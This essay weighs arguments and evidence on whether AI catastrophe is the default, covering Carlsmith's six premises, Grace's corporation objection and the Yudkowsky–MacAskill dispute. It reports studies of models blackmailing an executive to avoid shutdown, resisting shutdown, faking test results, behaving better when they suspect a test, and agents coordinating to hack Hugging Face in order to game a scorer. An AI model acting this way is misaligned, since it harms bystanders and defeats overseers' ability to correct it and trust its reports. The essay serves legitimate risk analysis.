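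An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. Nobody would survive a test that confirmed the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. But if defenders would treat any observation as consistent with the claim, observations can't give a doubter an independent reason to accept their premises.

One reply from defenders is that we can often predict where something will end up without predicting how it gets there. If you play chess against Stockfish, you can't predict its moves, but you can predict that you will lose. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, yet the chance that it lasts an hour is only about one in a billion billion. In both cases, though, we know the endpoint from long experience with similar games or atoms. And most forecasts of an endpoint also imply something about what happens along the way. A climate model that gives a temperature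 for 2100 also gives one for 2040, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell you where to look for it next month.

Another reply is that the charge applies equally to the critics. Defenders predicted early on that AI would become general and able to act by itself, and many people who disagreed have turned out to be wrong. A critic who now accepts this and disputes only the ending makes the same predictions as defenders about the years before it, so the evidence favours neither side. That may be true of some critics, but Barnett and colleagues commit themselves to the view that developers get roughly the motives they train for and can fix faults by patching them.

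If seeing something would make you more confident in a theory, then looking for it and not seeing it should make you less confident. Suppose a certain kind of misbehaviour has a 90 per cent chance of turning up if AIs have strange drives and a 30 per cent chance if they don't. Finding it triples the odds that AIs have strange drives, and failing to find it divides those odds by seven. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour as evidence in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online resources, so their theory can be tested, whether or not they present it that way. They can fairly say that a single polite conversation is weak evidence, since it is almost certain to occur whether or not AIs have strange drives. But if years of searching had turned up no misbehaviour, that would have counted heavily against their theory.

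### What each side should expect

The default claim is about superintelligence, but its premises have consequences for weaker AIs too. Roughly, the two sides should expect the following.

| Premise | If defenders are right | If critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent goals (Y2) | As AIs improve, their choices form a stable pattern, and they keep working towards the same results through longer tasks. | Choices vary with wording and context, and long tasks end in muddle or in what the user wanted. |
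| Convergent means (B3) | AIs with harmless tasks sometimes seek access, information or protection from shutdown without any prompting. | AIs do this only when a test invites it, and a clear instruction stops them. |
| Disregard for people (Y4) | AIs sometimes harm people who are in the way, though they know that people would object, and patches only move the problem. | Harm is rare and becomes rarer as developers correct it. |

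Bostrom's treacherous turn complicates the last row, because an AI could be faking good behaviour. But AIs are unlikely to become perfect deceivers suddenly. If the theory is right, there should be a period when some AIs can plan this deception but can't yet hide it, and developers should catch them.

### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences are coherent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, to choose the outcome they preferred from pairs of these, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and with the outcomes in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

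Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each outcome *x* gets a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), instead of a single number. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For example, if two outcomes have means of 2 and 1, and both variances are 1, the model should choose the first about 76 per cent of the time. The better such a formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

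The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences were less often circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and report some alarming values, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

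This is evidence about persistent goals, and it is better evidence than the coherence theorems because it concerns what training produces rather than what rationality requires. Anyone who thought that language models merely repeat scattered opinions from the internet has a reason to reconsider.

But the experiment measured preferences only through the models' answers to questions. A film critic can rank 500 films consistently and never try to make one. Similarly, a model that had learned how good most people would consider each outcome could answer consistently without tending to bring about the good ones. And because each model had to pick "A" or "B", it couldn't say that it had no preference or that the options weren't comparable. An agent with gaps in its preferences, like the one Thornley describes, would have had to pick a letter too. So the study provides evidence of a stable ranking,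 but a sceptic about persistent goals might also ask for evidence that the models pursue the outcomes they rank highly, which the study doesn't provide.

### Inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what happens when models fail. An agent with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, because it keeps aiming at the same wrong thing. An agent that is simply muddled should fail differently each time. Statisticians already have a way to separate these:

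error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the target, and variance is how widely the attempts scatter around their own average. If a rifle with a bent sight puts two shots 3 centimetres to the right of the target, the average squared error is 9, all of it from bias. If a rifle with a good sight and a loose barrel puts one shot 3 centimetres to the right and one 3 centimetres to the left, the error is again 9, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first rifle and 1 for the second.

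They measured this in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tests covered science, general knowledge, repairing software, and questions about AI safety. In all of them, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of this. But even among attempts at the same science question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate. When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. An AI with a settled wish to survive would probably answer more consistently.

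Larger models didn't reliably do better by this measure. In the Qwen3 family, they made more consistent errors than smaller models on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

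These results count against Y2, and they should worry anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings coherence. They are weaker evidence against catastrophe, partly because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error, which shrinks as models improve. If bias² falls from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 15, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, even though the model has become both less biased and less erratic.

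The tasks also had clear right answers, so there was little difference between what the developers wanted and what the tests measured. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar fear.

Part of their explanation is another counting argument. They argue that we shouldn't expect AIs to become optimizers of a fixed goal without considerable effort, because language models trace paths through an enormous space of possible states, and hardly any systems that do this act as such optimizers. As with other counting arguments, we can conclude little from this without an account of training. AI companies are also making a considerable effort to get AIs to finish long tasks.

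Errors also accumulate only if nothing corrects them. When the researchers averaged several answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They point out that an AI in the real world usually can't undo its actions and try again, but it can check its work along the way. They expect other kinds of error correction to make AIs more coherent too.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Many people know what they want and are erratic about getting it.

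### Blackmail and shutdown

Other experiments put models in situations where a harmful act would serve their goals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an imaginary firm. In the best-known version, the emails reveal that an executive is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, and models from several other companies did so in about 80 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but didn't eliminate it. Yudkowsky and Soares report, in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that in a more extreme scenario nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.

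The study bears more on convergent means and disregard for people than on persistent goals, because the researchers usually supplied the goal. They also wrote the scenario so that harmless options wouldn't work and the compromising secret was among the few things the model read. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may be continuing a familiar plot. Anthropic's report on Opus 4, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote, said that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself. It sometimes turned to blackmail when those weren't available and its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. In the released version, such acts were rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models.

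When Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, it resorted to blackmail in about 55 per cent of trials, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that the models were only playing a part, because a model playing a part should be more willing to blackmail when it thinks the situation is staged. The result also suggests that AIs may behave better in tests than in real use, which would make tests a less reliable guide to how they will behave.

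A sceptic should accept from this evidence that current models can reason their way to harming someone who threatens their goal, and that they sometimes act on that reasoning. A sceptic can still doubt that models would do so often outside scenarios designed to leave them few other options.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested instrumental goals more directly in 2025. Its researchers gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could carry on, even when explicitly told not to, and under some conditions they did so in up to 97 per cent of trials. This is close to what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot, because the models had no obvious use for survival except to finish the task.

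Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models might have been confused about which instruction mattered more, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they told the models they tested that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's researchers also found that the wording of the instructions made a large difference. So the experiment supports B3 in its modest form, that an AI with a task may treat shutdown as an obstacle. It doesn't show that AIs will resist people who make it clear that they want to switch them off. Carlsmith's hope for AIs that follow instructions safely depends on this distinction.

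### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents did serious harm that nobody had scripted. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into computer systems, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company. According to METR's independent investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI discovered its agents' likely role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its own technical report, also published in August.

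METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. On this account, they were pursuing something close to the task OpenAI had given them, by means OpenAI would never have approved.

This attack should do more than any other evidence here to change a sceptic's mind about convergent means. Information, access and allies are useful for getting a high score, as they are for almost any goal, and the agents acquired all three without a story that pushed them to do so. The attack is also evidence against the expectation that agents will become incoherent on long tasks, since hundreds of them worked towards one goal. This may be partly because agents that share messages can correct each other's mistakes.

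It is less clear evidence of disregard for people. The agents treated a company outside the test as an acceptable target, but the evaluation had asked them to break into things, so breaking into the company was a much smaller step than it would be for an agent doing ordinary office work. About 500 agents didn't join, and METR's account of the motive doesn't suggest that those that did wanted to survive or to gain power over people.

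Barnett and colleagues had written eight months earlier that the most plausible risks from future AI are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend. They could reasonably classify the attack as reward hacking and say it fits their view. But many people find reward hacking reassuring because the familiar examples are small, like a program that fakes the results of its own tests. After July 2026, a prediction of only reward hacking has to include the possibility of a large coordinated attack on a bystander.

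### Alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs have "alien drives", which merely happen to produce helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions. As evidence they list cases from 2025, including the blackmail and the willingness to kill. They also cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which faked its results on programming tasks, apologised when a user caught it, and went back to cheating. In other cases they list, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

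Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human. Hitler was a real person, and people cheat, flatter and blackmail. So the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than the theory of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare in AIs, as it is in people.

The list doesn't help much in choosing between the two theories. Language models learn from human writing, so when they misbehave, they will tend to do it in ways people have written about, such as blackmail, even if their motives are nothing like ours.

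Yudkowsky and Soares have better examples of strangeness. Models have described their hunger pangs, and their conversations with each other can turn into gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. People can also find odd strings of text that make a model abandon its rules. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this last example because nobody has shown that superintelligent AIs will face inputs chosen to trip them up. That seems too quick, since hackers already search for such inputs. But strange behaviour isn't always evidence of strange *drives*. A model that invents a holiday with an ex-wife may just be bad at keeping track of facts about itself.

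The cases involving delusions are stronger evidence. If you ask ChatGPT whether it is harmful to encourage someone in a psychotic delusion, it will say yes, but it has sometimes encouraged such delusions hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI can know what friendliness requires without acting on it. They admit that they can only speculate about the reason, and that the model may in some sense forget what it knows in the middle of a long conversation. Whatever the reason, its developers didn't get the behaviour they wanted, which supports Y3. These cases are only weak evidence for Y4, since people also flatter friends when they know they shouldn't, and most of them care about those friends.

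One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues called the dispute a distraction, because a superintelligent human might be just as dangerous. Another replied that this is a different argument from the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. Both are right. Giving one person unlimited power could easily end in tyranny, which might also be an existential catastrophe. But hardly any tyrant would want a world without people, so someone who bases the argument on human drives instead of alien ones loses the main reason to expect extinction.

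Barnett and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making humans more intelligent, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. That follows if the AIs are similar, but the fact that AIs share our vices is poor evidence that they also share the affections and scruples that usually restrain those vices.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't therefore 95 per cent nice. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* they compare a model's personalities to masks, and say that the machinery that chooses the mask is what matters. If so, MechaHitler was also a mask, and is no better evidence about the machinery than the cheerful assistant is. To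 learn how the masks are chosen, researchers would have to look inside the models or find out which conditions reliably produce each mask.

### From these systems to much stronger ones

Nobody has observed an AI that could have taken over the world and knew it. The models in the blackmail study could at most have ruined a fictional executive, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have defeated humanity to stop OpenAI from permanently shutting them down. An AI's behaviour when it can't take over, whether good or bad, is only indirect evidence of what it would do if it could.

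In larger language models, preferences became more consistent, while mistakes on the hardest questions became, if anything, less consistent. Someone could extend the first trend and expect a superintelligence to be a maximizer, or extend the second and expect it to be very capable but make inconsistent mistakes. Extending the trends doesn't settle the matter, since the models studied resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a superintelligence.

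Yudkowsky and Soares warn that what we learn from language models might become useless once AIs modify themselves or a new kind of algorithm replaces the present one. The warning appears in the same part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as their list of misbehaviour. If that happens, both the reassuring evidence and the evidence for alien drives lose their value. They can still use their list against anyone who says that making AIs reliably kind is already easy. To use it as evidence about what a superintelligence would want, they have to assume that the superintelligence will resemble today's models in the respects that matter. Barnett and colleagues may then make the same assumption about the millions of conversations in which nothing went wrong.

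## If the disputed premises are argued for openly, is catastrophe still the default, and who must prove what?

Neither mathematics nor the behaviour of today's AIs settles the disputed premises. A defender of the default claim can still avoid begging the question by stating each premise, giving reasons for it and saying how likely it is. But any doubt about a premise carries over to the conclusion, so the defender may show only that catastrophe is a serious risk, not that it is the default.

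### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to argue for the premises openly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He divides the case into six premises, estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the estimates. He tries not to rely on the idea of a utility maximizer, and he puts less weight than some earlier writers on an extremely rapid takeoff, two of the assumptions that critics object to most.

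Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AIs outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate idea of what they could do with power over people. An AI could qualify without being a superintelligence.

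| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some APS systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
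| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

Premises 3 and 5 lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build an AI that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only an AI that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually faces. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many faults unless the AI hides them. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

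Premise 5 comes close to stating the conclusion, but Carlsmith gives it a probability of only 40 per cent and offers reasons on both sides, so he isn't assuming it. A sceptic who thinks 40 per cent is too high can say why without accepting anything about catastrophe.

The default claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence without any special success in making AI safe, so Carlsmith's 5 per cent is not an estimate of its probability. His figure allows for a 35 per cent chance that nobody will be able to build even an APS system by 2070. Without that allowance, it rises to about 8 per cent. We can come closest to the default claim with his list by supposing that premises 1 to 3 are all true. The other three then give 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 25 per cent.

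So on Carlsmith's 2021 figures, catastrophe is less likely than not, even if safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. The figure for a true superintelligence might be higher, since people would find it harder to correct than a system that barely counts as APS. Carlsmith held all these numbers lightly, and in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he gave a range of estimates from 0.1 to 40 per cent.

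### Chains and routes

A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book used the same kind of arithmetic to argue against their near-certainty. If five things have to go wrong, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 33 per cent.

The first of these results rules out near-certainty but is consistent with the default claim, because 59 per cent is still more likely than not. With five premises, each needs a probability of just over 87 per cent to keep the conclusion above 50 per cent. A defender of the default claim can therefore have real but modest doubts about every premise.

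The blogger's own estimate is far lower. He gives a 90 per cent chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training will leave them catastrophically misaligned, and a 30 per cent chance that better methods will then fail too. He adds a 40 per cent chance that people won't shut the project down after a near miss, and an 80 per cent chance that the AI could defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.6 per cent, which he still considers an outrageous risk to take.

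Yudkowsky has a name for what can go wrong in sums like this, the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes three ways in which it could affect his own estimate:

- People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too low a probability.
- People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise drags the answer down.
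- The conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false. Somebody might build APS systems out of curiosity, for instance, without any strong incentive.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first of these can matter. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is very hard. If it is, each of five things has a 95 per cent chance of going wrong, and if alignment is easy, each has a 50 per cent chance. Before we know which is true, each has a 72.5 per cent chance, and multiplying five of those gives a 20 per cent chance that all five go wrong. The right answer is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.5⁵, about 40 per cent, because once the first two or three things have gone wrong, we should suspect that alignment is hard and raise our estimates for the rest.

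The blogger says that his estimates are conditional in this way. Still, he gives better alignment methods a 70 per cent chance of success even assuming that ordinary training has produced AIs that would kill or disempower everyone. If he lowered that chance to 40 per cent, his total probability of catastrophe would double.

Carlsmith doesn't think people should stop dividing arguments into steps, because a short argument can hide how many things have to be true. As a check, he reworked his own six-premise argument into three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got roughly 5 per cent. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. One commenter on the draft added that good forecasters often break questions into steps, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen.

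One way for defenders who expect catastrophe to resist a low total is to say that the premises are close to certain. Five premises at 98 per cent each give 90 per cent, so the total can still be high. But defenders need evidence strong enough for such figures, and it is hard to see how the case that AIs' goals will leave people out (Y4) could justify 98 per cent when it rests so heavily on an analogy with evolution.

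Their other answer is that catastrophe could come about in several ways. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that Nate Soares objected to Carlsmith's approach on these grounds. The reviewer similarly argues that Carlsmith should ask how people might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. Reaching that state could take a long series of successes. For example, the first developers might have to make their AI safe, everyone else might have to do the same, and the arrangement might have to last.

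If there are three independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 40 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 78 per cent. But if every route requires misaligned AIs, and there is a 40 per cent chance that AIs will be misaligned, the total can't exceed 40 per cent however many routes people list. Another comment on Carlsmith's draft was that a list of not-too-improbable routes can mislead people just as a chain of premises can. With either method, people have to ask how far the routes or premises depend on the same facts.

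### What "by default" leaves out

In 2024 Katja Grace and two co-authors set out what they took to be a strong form of the usual case, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. It has three premises:

- If people develop superhuman AI, at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed.
- The outcomes that those systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
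- If most superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace and her co-authors conclude that superhuman AI is likely to bring about a future as bad as extinction "by default". But three premises that are "likely", "probable" and "very likely" don't guarantee a likely conclusion. Probabilities of 70, 70 and 90 per cent, for example, multiply to about 44 per cent. Grace and her co-authors seem aware of this. They call the argument suggestive but not watertight, and say only that the conclusion has a "non-negligible" probability. They add that whether the argument works is "a quantitative question", which depends on how many AIs have bad goals, how different those goals are from ours, and how much more capable the AIs are than everyone else.

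By "default" they mean what would happen if nobody made any further special effort to reduce the danger. They leave such efforts out because they want to help people decide whether to make them, not because they think the efforts are unlikely. A doctor might similarly say that an infection is fatal by default, meaning without antibiotics, even though nearly all her patients take antibiotics and recover. Carlsmith's estimate is more like a prognosis, since premises 4 and 5 allow for what people would do once things began to go wrong. So a defender could accept his 5 per cent and still think catastrophe is the default in the doctor's sense.

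That defender would have to be careful about which efforts count as special. If special efforts include anything that might prevent a catastrophe, the claim is only that catastrophe will happen unless something prevents it, which is true by definition. To make a substantive claim about AI, the defender has to count as ordinary whatever companies would do anyway to make their products work, including training them to follow instructions and testing them before release. Much of the disagreement over the default claim is about how much those ordinary efforts will do to prevent catastrophe.

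### Would the argument condemn corporations?

Grace's most general objection, from her 2022 list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, is that the same reasoning applies to corporations. A corporation behaves as if it has goals, because that is profitable. Nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals humanity would want, and pursuing revenue without limit could do enormous harm. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual. If the reasoning held, we should expect corporations to take control of the future. They do seek power and cause problems, but hardly anyone thinks they will end humanity.

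She anticipates three replies: that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them; that corporations aren't clever enough; and that they aren't coherent enough. She says any of these might be right, but the argument about AI then has to include it as a premise, so that the argument applies to AIs and not to corporations.

The reply about coherence is the weakest, since today's AIs are often incoherent too. The reply about people is much better, and Carlsmith gives a version of it. He grants that organisations are far more capable than individuals in some ways, especially at work that people can divide. But organisations are limited by human abilities and guided by human values, which would not be true of a corporation with no humans in it. If a chemical company's directors decided to poison a city's reservoir, they would need employees to carry out the plan, any of whom could refuse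 or call the police.

The reply about cleverness also has some merit. A corporation can't think much better than its best people, and other organisations with equally clever people oppose it. A superintelligence would outperform all of those people. But Grace points out that it should be compared with people who have the best available tools, including other AIs, and that nobody knows how big its advantage over them would be.

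Her objection therefore succeeds against the claim that goals, slightly wrong values and superhuman ability are enough for catastrophe, because corporations arguably have all three. It doesn't refute the default claim, because defenders can add that the AIs would be far more capable than human organisations and would have nobody inside to restrain them. They have to argue for the first addition, but the second is plainly true of an AI that works by itself. Corporations will also become a less comforting comparison as they replace their employees with AIs, because they will lose the people who have restrained them.

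### Is a 10 per cent chance of ruin enough?

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period in which AIs go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, when people could use each generation of AIs to help align the next.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that MacAskill had to believe alignment was easy enough for researchers to solve with the help of weak AIs, and that progress would be slow enough to give them time. In Bensinger's view, MacAskill also had to believe that the least careful companies would behave responsibly or be stopped by the others, and that whoever ended up with superintelligence would use it well. Bensinger said he wasn't just multiplying the probabilities of each stage, but he found it hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in all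 of this together. He argued that this left at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He did want people to be able to slow AI down, and he thought the present situation was crazy. He called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, for example 1 to 40 per cent, and put himself near the bottom of that range. But he said the book did not argue for a 10 per cent chance of ruin, and he had not been arguing against that figure. He added that someone could consistently believe that the risk was 10 per cent and that only a worldwide ban would reduce it, but he didn't know anyone who did.

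Buck Shlegeris agreed with MacAskill on this point. He thought much weaker claims than the book's were enough to settle most practical questions. But since Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely, he thought reviewers could reasonably respond to that claim. Bensinger accepted that such responses were reasonable, but wished that critics who agreed with him about what governments should do would say so more loudly.

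MacAskill is right about what the book argues, as its title makes clear. Bensinger's plane analogy gives a good reason to take a 10 per cent risk very seriously, but at those odds nine planes in ten land safely. Someone who defends the default claim by arguing that the risk is at least 10 per cent is defending a weaker claim. One defender of the book did this openly. He said that anyone who came away from such a short, introductory book as pessimistic as its authors was making a mistake, and that its purpose was to persuade people to take the danger seriously. Another reader asked why the book had that title if that was its purpose.

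Bensinger had called present safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill also asked how anyone could be so sure that all of it would be insufficient, even with help from AIs and any extra time that people managed to gain. A reader replied by asking why anyone should be confident that it would be *sufficient*.

### Who has to prove what

Both questions are fair, but neither answers the other, because someone can be unsure whether AI will lead to catastrophe or be safe. People need to justify as much confidence as they claim. A participant in another online discussion applied this to both sides. Anyone who says there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will kill us has to justify it. But many people who want to slow AI down say only that the chance is at least 5 per cent, or that nobody knows. Anyone who rejects even that is claiming to be nearly certain of safety, and has to justify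 that too.

Calling catastrophe the default makes optimists seem to be asking for an exception, so it seems to be their job to prove that AI will be safe. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what to do. Regulators make drug companies show that a new drug is safe before they can sell it, because a mistake could be terrible. But the rule isn't evidence that an untested drug is lethal, and most untested drugs aren't. Likewise, a government could reasonably forbid anyone to build a superintelligence without proof that it was safe, even if catastrophe weren't the most likely outcome. Anyone who concludes from such a rule that catastrophe is likely has assumed that conclusion, not argued for it.

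Bensinger made the opposite complaint when he commented on Carlsmith's draft. He pointed out that an estimate of 5 per cent means being 95 per cent confident that the catastrophe *won't* happen by 2070, which seemed to him a lot of confidence for something so uncertain. He thought people treated high estimates as extreme and low ones as cautious, and he objected that "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism." He was right, but uncertainty isn't an argument for pessimism either. Carlsmith agreed that looking at the higher estimates is more cautious for planning, but he wanted to keep that separate from his best guess, which he thought people could distort in either direction.

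Defenders also charge that critics beg the question themselves by assuming safety, and some critics do. Those who say that AI is only a tool, without arguing for it, assume the point in dispute, and the spread of AI agents has made it a poor assumption. Others assume that people will correct AIs as fast as the AIs become dangerous. Bensinger compares them to a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day, even though the army will eventually be big enough.

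Bensinger's colleagues have a better example, because it actually happened. For years people debated whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of a sealed computer, but when companies built powerful AIs, they connected them to the internet as fast as they could. Anyone who expects people to correct AIs in time has to consider what companies do, not only what a careful company could do.

But one can argue, rather than assume, that correction will keep pace. Carlsmith avoids begging the question against either side by giving reasons for both. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He expects frightening AI failures to provoke laws, recalls and perhaps international bans. But he says correction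 could still fall behind if AI improves too quickly, if safer methods cost so much that careful companies can't keep up, or if misaligned AIs behave well for years after their release.

Another complaint is that critics only look for flaws in other people's arguments. One defender observed that people who expect doom have published models and arguments for anyone to attack, while their opponents are a scattered group who say the evidence isn't good enough. He said that if optimists had instead published a long argument that AI would go well, it would have been just as easy to find flaws in it.

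Critics can answer that rejecting an argument doesn't commit them to a forecast, just as a juror can disbelieve the main witness without naming the real murderer. The reviewer for Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Someone could make this criticism of the argument whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

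For the same reason, a failed argument for doom is not an argument for safety. One of the book's defenders said that a lack of proof reflects the evidence people have gathered and is not in itself a reason to think the conclusion false. A sceptic replied that if the leading experts write a whole book without convincing evidence, that does count against them. The sceptic is right if the experts would have been more likely to find such evidence had their conclusion been true. But if the evidence would be hard to find either way, as it might be for a machine that nobody has built, we learn little from the book's failure.

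A critic can reject the case for AI catastrophe without showing that AI is safe, just as a juror can acquit without proof of innocence. But a company that builds more powerful AI because it finds that case unconvincing is relying on a forecast that the AI will probably be safe. It owes the people it puts at risk reasons for that forecast, and pointing out gaps in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't provide them.
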